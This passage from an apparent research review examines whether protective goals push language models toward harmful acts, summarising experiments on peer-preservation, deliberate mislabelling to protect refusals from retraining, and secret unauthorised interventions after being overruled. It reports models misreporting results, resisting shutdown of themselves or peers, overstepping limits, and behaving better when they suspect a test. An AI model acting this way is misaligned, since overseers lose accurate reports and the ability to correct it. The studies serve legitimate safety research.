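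Jaipersaud and Creager first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms. This gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. They then predicted the model's choice in a conflict with the formula

log-odds of choosing the harm ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. This explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that they had kept out of the calculation. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. The model therefore behaved roughly as if it were weighing the value of its goal against its dislike of the means, as Carlsmith supposed an agent would when deciding whether to seize power.

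How often the model chose harm depended heavily on how it encountered the conflict. All results in the table are for the same 94 conflicts, each set in a fictional scenario.

| What the model had to do | Rate of harmful action |
|---|---|
| Choose one of two labelled options | 37.5% |
| Describe its next step in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Take its next step with a software tool | 73.8% |
| Work through a mailbox in which the harmful option is spelled out | 45.3% |
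| The same, but work out for itself which action would save the goal | 25.4% |
| The same, but also find the relevant messages | 2.8% |

The first figure is a probability calculated from the model's scores for the two answers. The three mailbox figures each come from 1,880 runs.

The 2.8% rate is low partly because 84% of those runs ended without the model either committing the harm or refusing it. Of the remaining runs, about one in six ended in harm. A more capable model would presumably find the messages more often, so its rate could be higher, unless it also refused more often. The 45.3% rate comes from a version in which the prompt described the harmful act as the only way for the model to save its goal, so it shows how the model behaves when someone has already ruled out every peaceful way to protect something.

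Giving an agent a protective goal doesn't guarantee that it will protect people. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested agents responsible for the crew of a simulated lunar habitat. After attackers interfered with them, the agents shut down the habitat's life support in 90 episodes.

### Protecting another AI without being asked

In some tests the protective goal came from the model. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models ordinary tasks that, if done honestly, would lead to another AI's shutdown. In one task, the model had to grade a year of financial results that showed steady losses. Company rules therefore called for the lowest grade, which would trigger the shutdown.

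All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another AI, at rates of up to 99%. Some misreported their findings, some interfered with the shutdown, and some behaved well only when they thought they were being watched.

The conditions differed in the other AI's record as a colleague, which was cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10 respectively. The models protected even uncooperative colleagues, but protected cooperative ones more.

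The prompt in the tests by Potter and colleagues didn't mention protecting the other AI, as Dawn Song, one of the researchers, points out in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). This makes the tests better evidence of an unprompted tendency than tests that tell a model to pursue its goal at all costs. However, they did give the model a history of working with the other AI, and they made the shutdown depend on the model's own report.

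*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and colleague, found effects in the same direction as the original study for most tasks across five of the models. The rates were less consistent, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 coming within ten percentage points of the original figures and Gemini 3 Flash differing by more than 20.

The replication then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. Across the four models tested, results did not differ significantly between the two versions. This counts against the models being loyal to other AIs in particular. They may have been reluctant to harm any colleague, which would be a more familiar motive, but their supervisors would still get a false report.

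In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected colleagues less than smaller models did, although the decline wasn't steady. One explanation in the replication is that small models are worse at noticing a test. If so, the larger models' better behaviour might not carry over to real work. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect colleagues more but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less.

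Information about another AI may also affect whether a model protects itself. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment in which models made decisions about their own shutdown with or without such information. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases without the information and 43% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2% and 83%. Of the four models tested, some overrode their instructions, some openly refused, and some complied fully.

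### Protecting values in future models

An experiment that changed only one sentence provides perhaps the clearest evidence that a model will act to preserve something. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to read a transcript and label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

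In the standard version, the prompt added that the developer would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest answer would help train the refusals away. In the reversed version, an honest answer would help preserve them. A third version didn't mention any such use. Each model answered 90 times per version.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time in the standard version, 16.7% in the reversed version and 27.8% when the prompt gave no use for the label. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the standard version and 3.3% in the reversed one. Nobody had told the models to protect anything. The transcripts and correct answers were the same throughout, so the difference must come from what the models expected to happen to the labels.

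Models from other developers gave the wrong label much less often in the standard version, with rates ranging from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about things that Claude models tend to care about, and every refusal in those transcripts came from a Claude model.

The models mislabelled less often when they had a legitimate alternative. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, and in 75.6% of cases the model returned no valid label, mostly because it refused. When Lynch and colleagues instead kept the original definition and added an option to decline, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 4.4% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did so 26.7% of the time. When refusing was easy, the models therefore often refused openly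 instead of mislabelling protectively, but not always.

A second experiment gave models more freedom to act. In the scenario, a model worked as a research agent at a fictional AI company, on a training run that would remove another model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent had already objected that this would stop the other model from withdrawing consent, but its managers had overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

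Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid one intervention. The other ten models never hid an intervention, but all of them sometimes stopped or changed the work and told the team. This happened in as few as 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 and as many as 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

This scenario steered the model more strongly. The model found messages in which it had already taken a side, so it may partly have been staying in character. Lynch and colleagues had also searched for situations that would produce failures, and they warn against ranking models by the results.

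Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It intervened secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so there is little sign that suspicion affected whether it did so, though the numbers are small. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

Suspicion of being tested seems to have mattered more in an earlier study. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. If other models behave similarly, tests that they can recognise will make them look safer than they are. Anthropic also said at the time that it had seen no evidence of this kind of misbehaviour in real deployments.

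### Protective and productive goals

None of these studies compared protective goals with productive ones while keeping everything else the same, so they don't establish whether telling a model to preserve something makes it more or less likely to overstep than telling it to produce something.

In an earlier Anthropic study, Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models harmless business goals, then either threatened to replace them or changed the company's direction so that it conflicted with the goal. Models from every developer took harmful actions in at least some cases. A model can thus start protecting its own position when threatened, even if its goal gave it nothing in particular to protect. Harmful behaviour by a model guarding a hospital might likewise come from the threat alone, rather than from the protective wording of its goal.

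Jaipersaud and Creager included both productive and protective goals, but sorted them by whom they affected and how important they were. The two plainly productive goals were finishing a weekly report and finishing a three-month project. Comparing these with saving a hundred lives would mostly measure the effect of importance. The model also treated failing to serve American interests as worse than having its harmlessness trained away, but one such pair is little evidence about productive and protective goals in general.

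A fair test would give two groups of models the same stakes, budget, opponents and opportunities to deceive people. One group would have to keep 40 hospital beds open, and the other would have to open 40 new ones. The test would also need a version in which nobody threatens the existing beds. The regulation results suggest that the models guarding those beds would then do very little, while the others would still have 40 beds to open.

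Such a test would also need to measure power more directly. Most of the language-model experiments recorded single acts, such as a false label, a threat or an unauthorised change. To find out whether a protective goal leads a model to build up resources, watch people more closely or make itself hard to remove, researchers would have to let it run long enough to do those things and also give it an easier way to protect what it is meant to protect.
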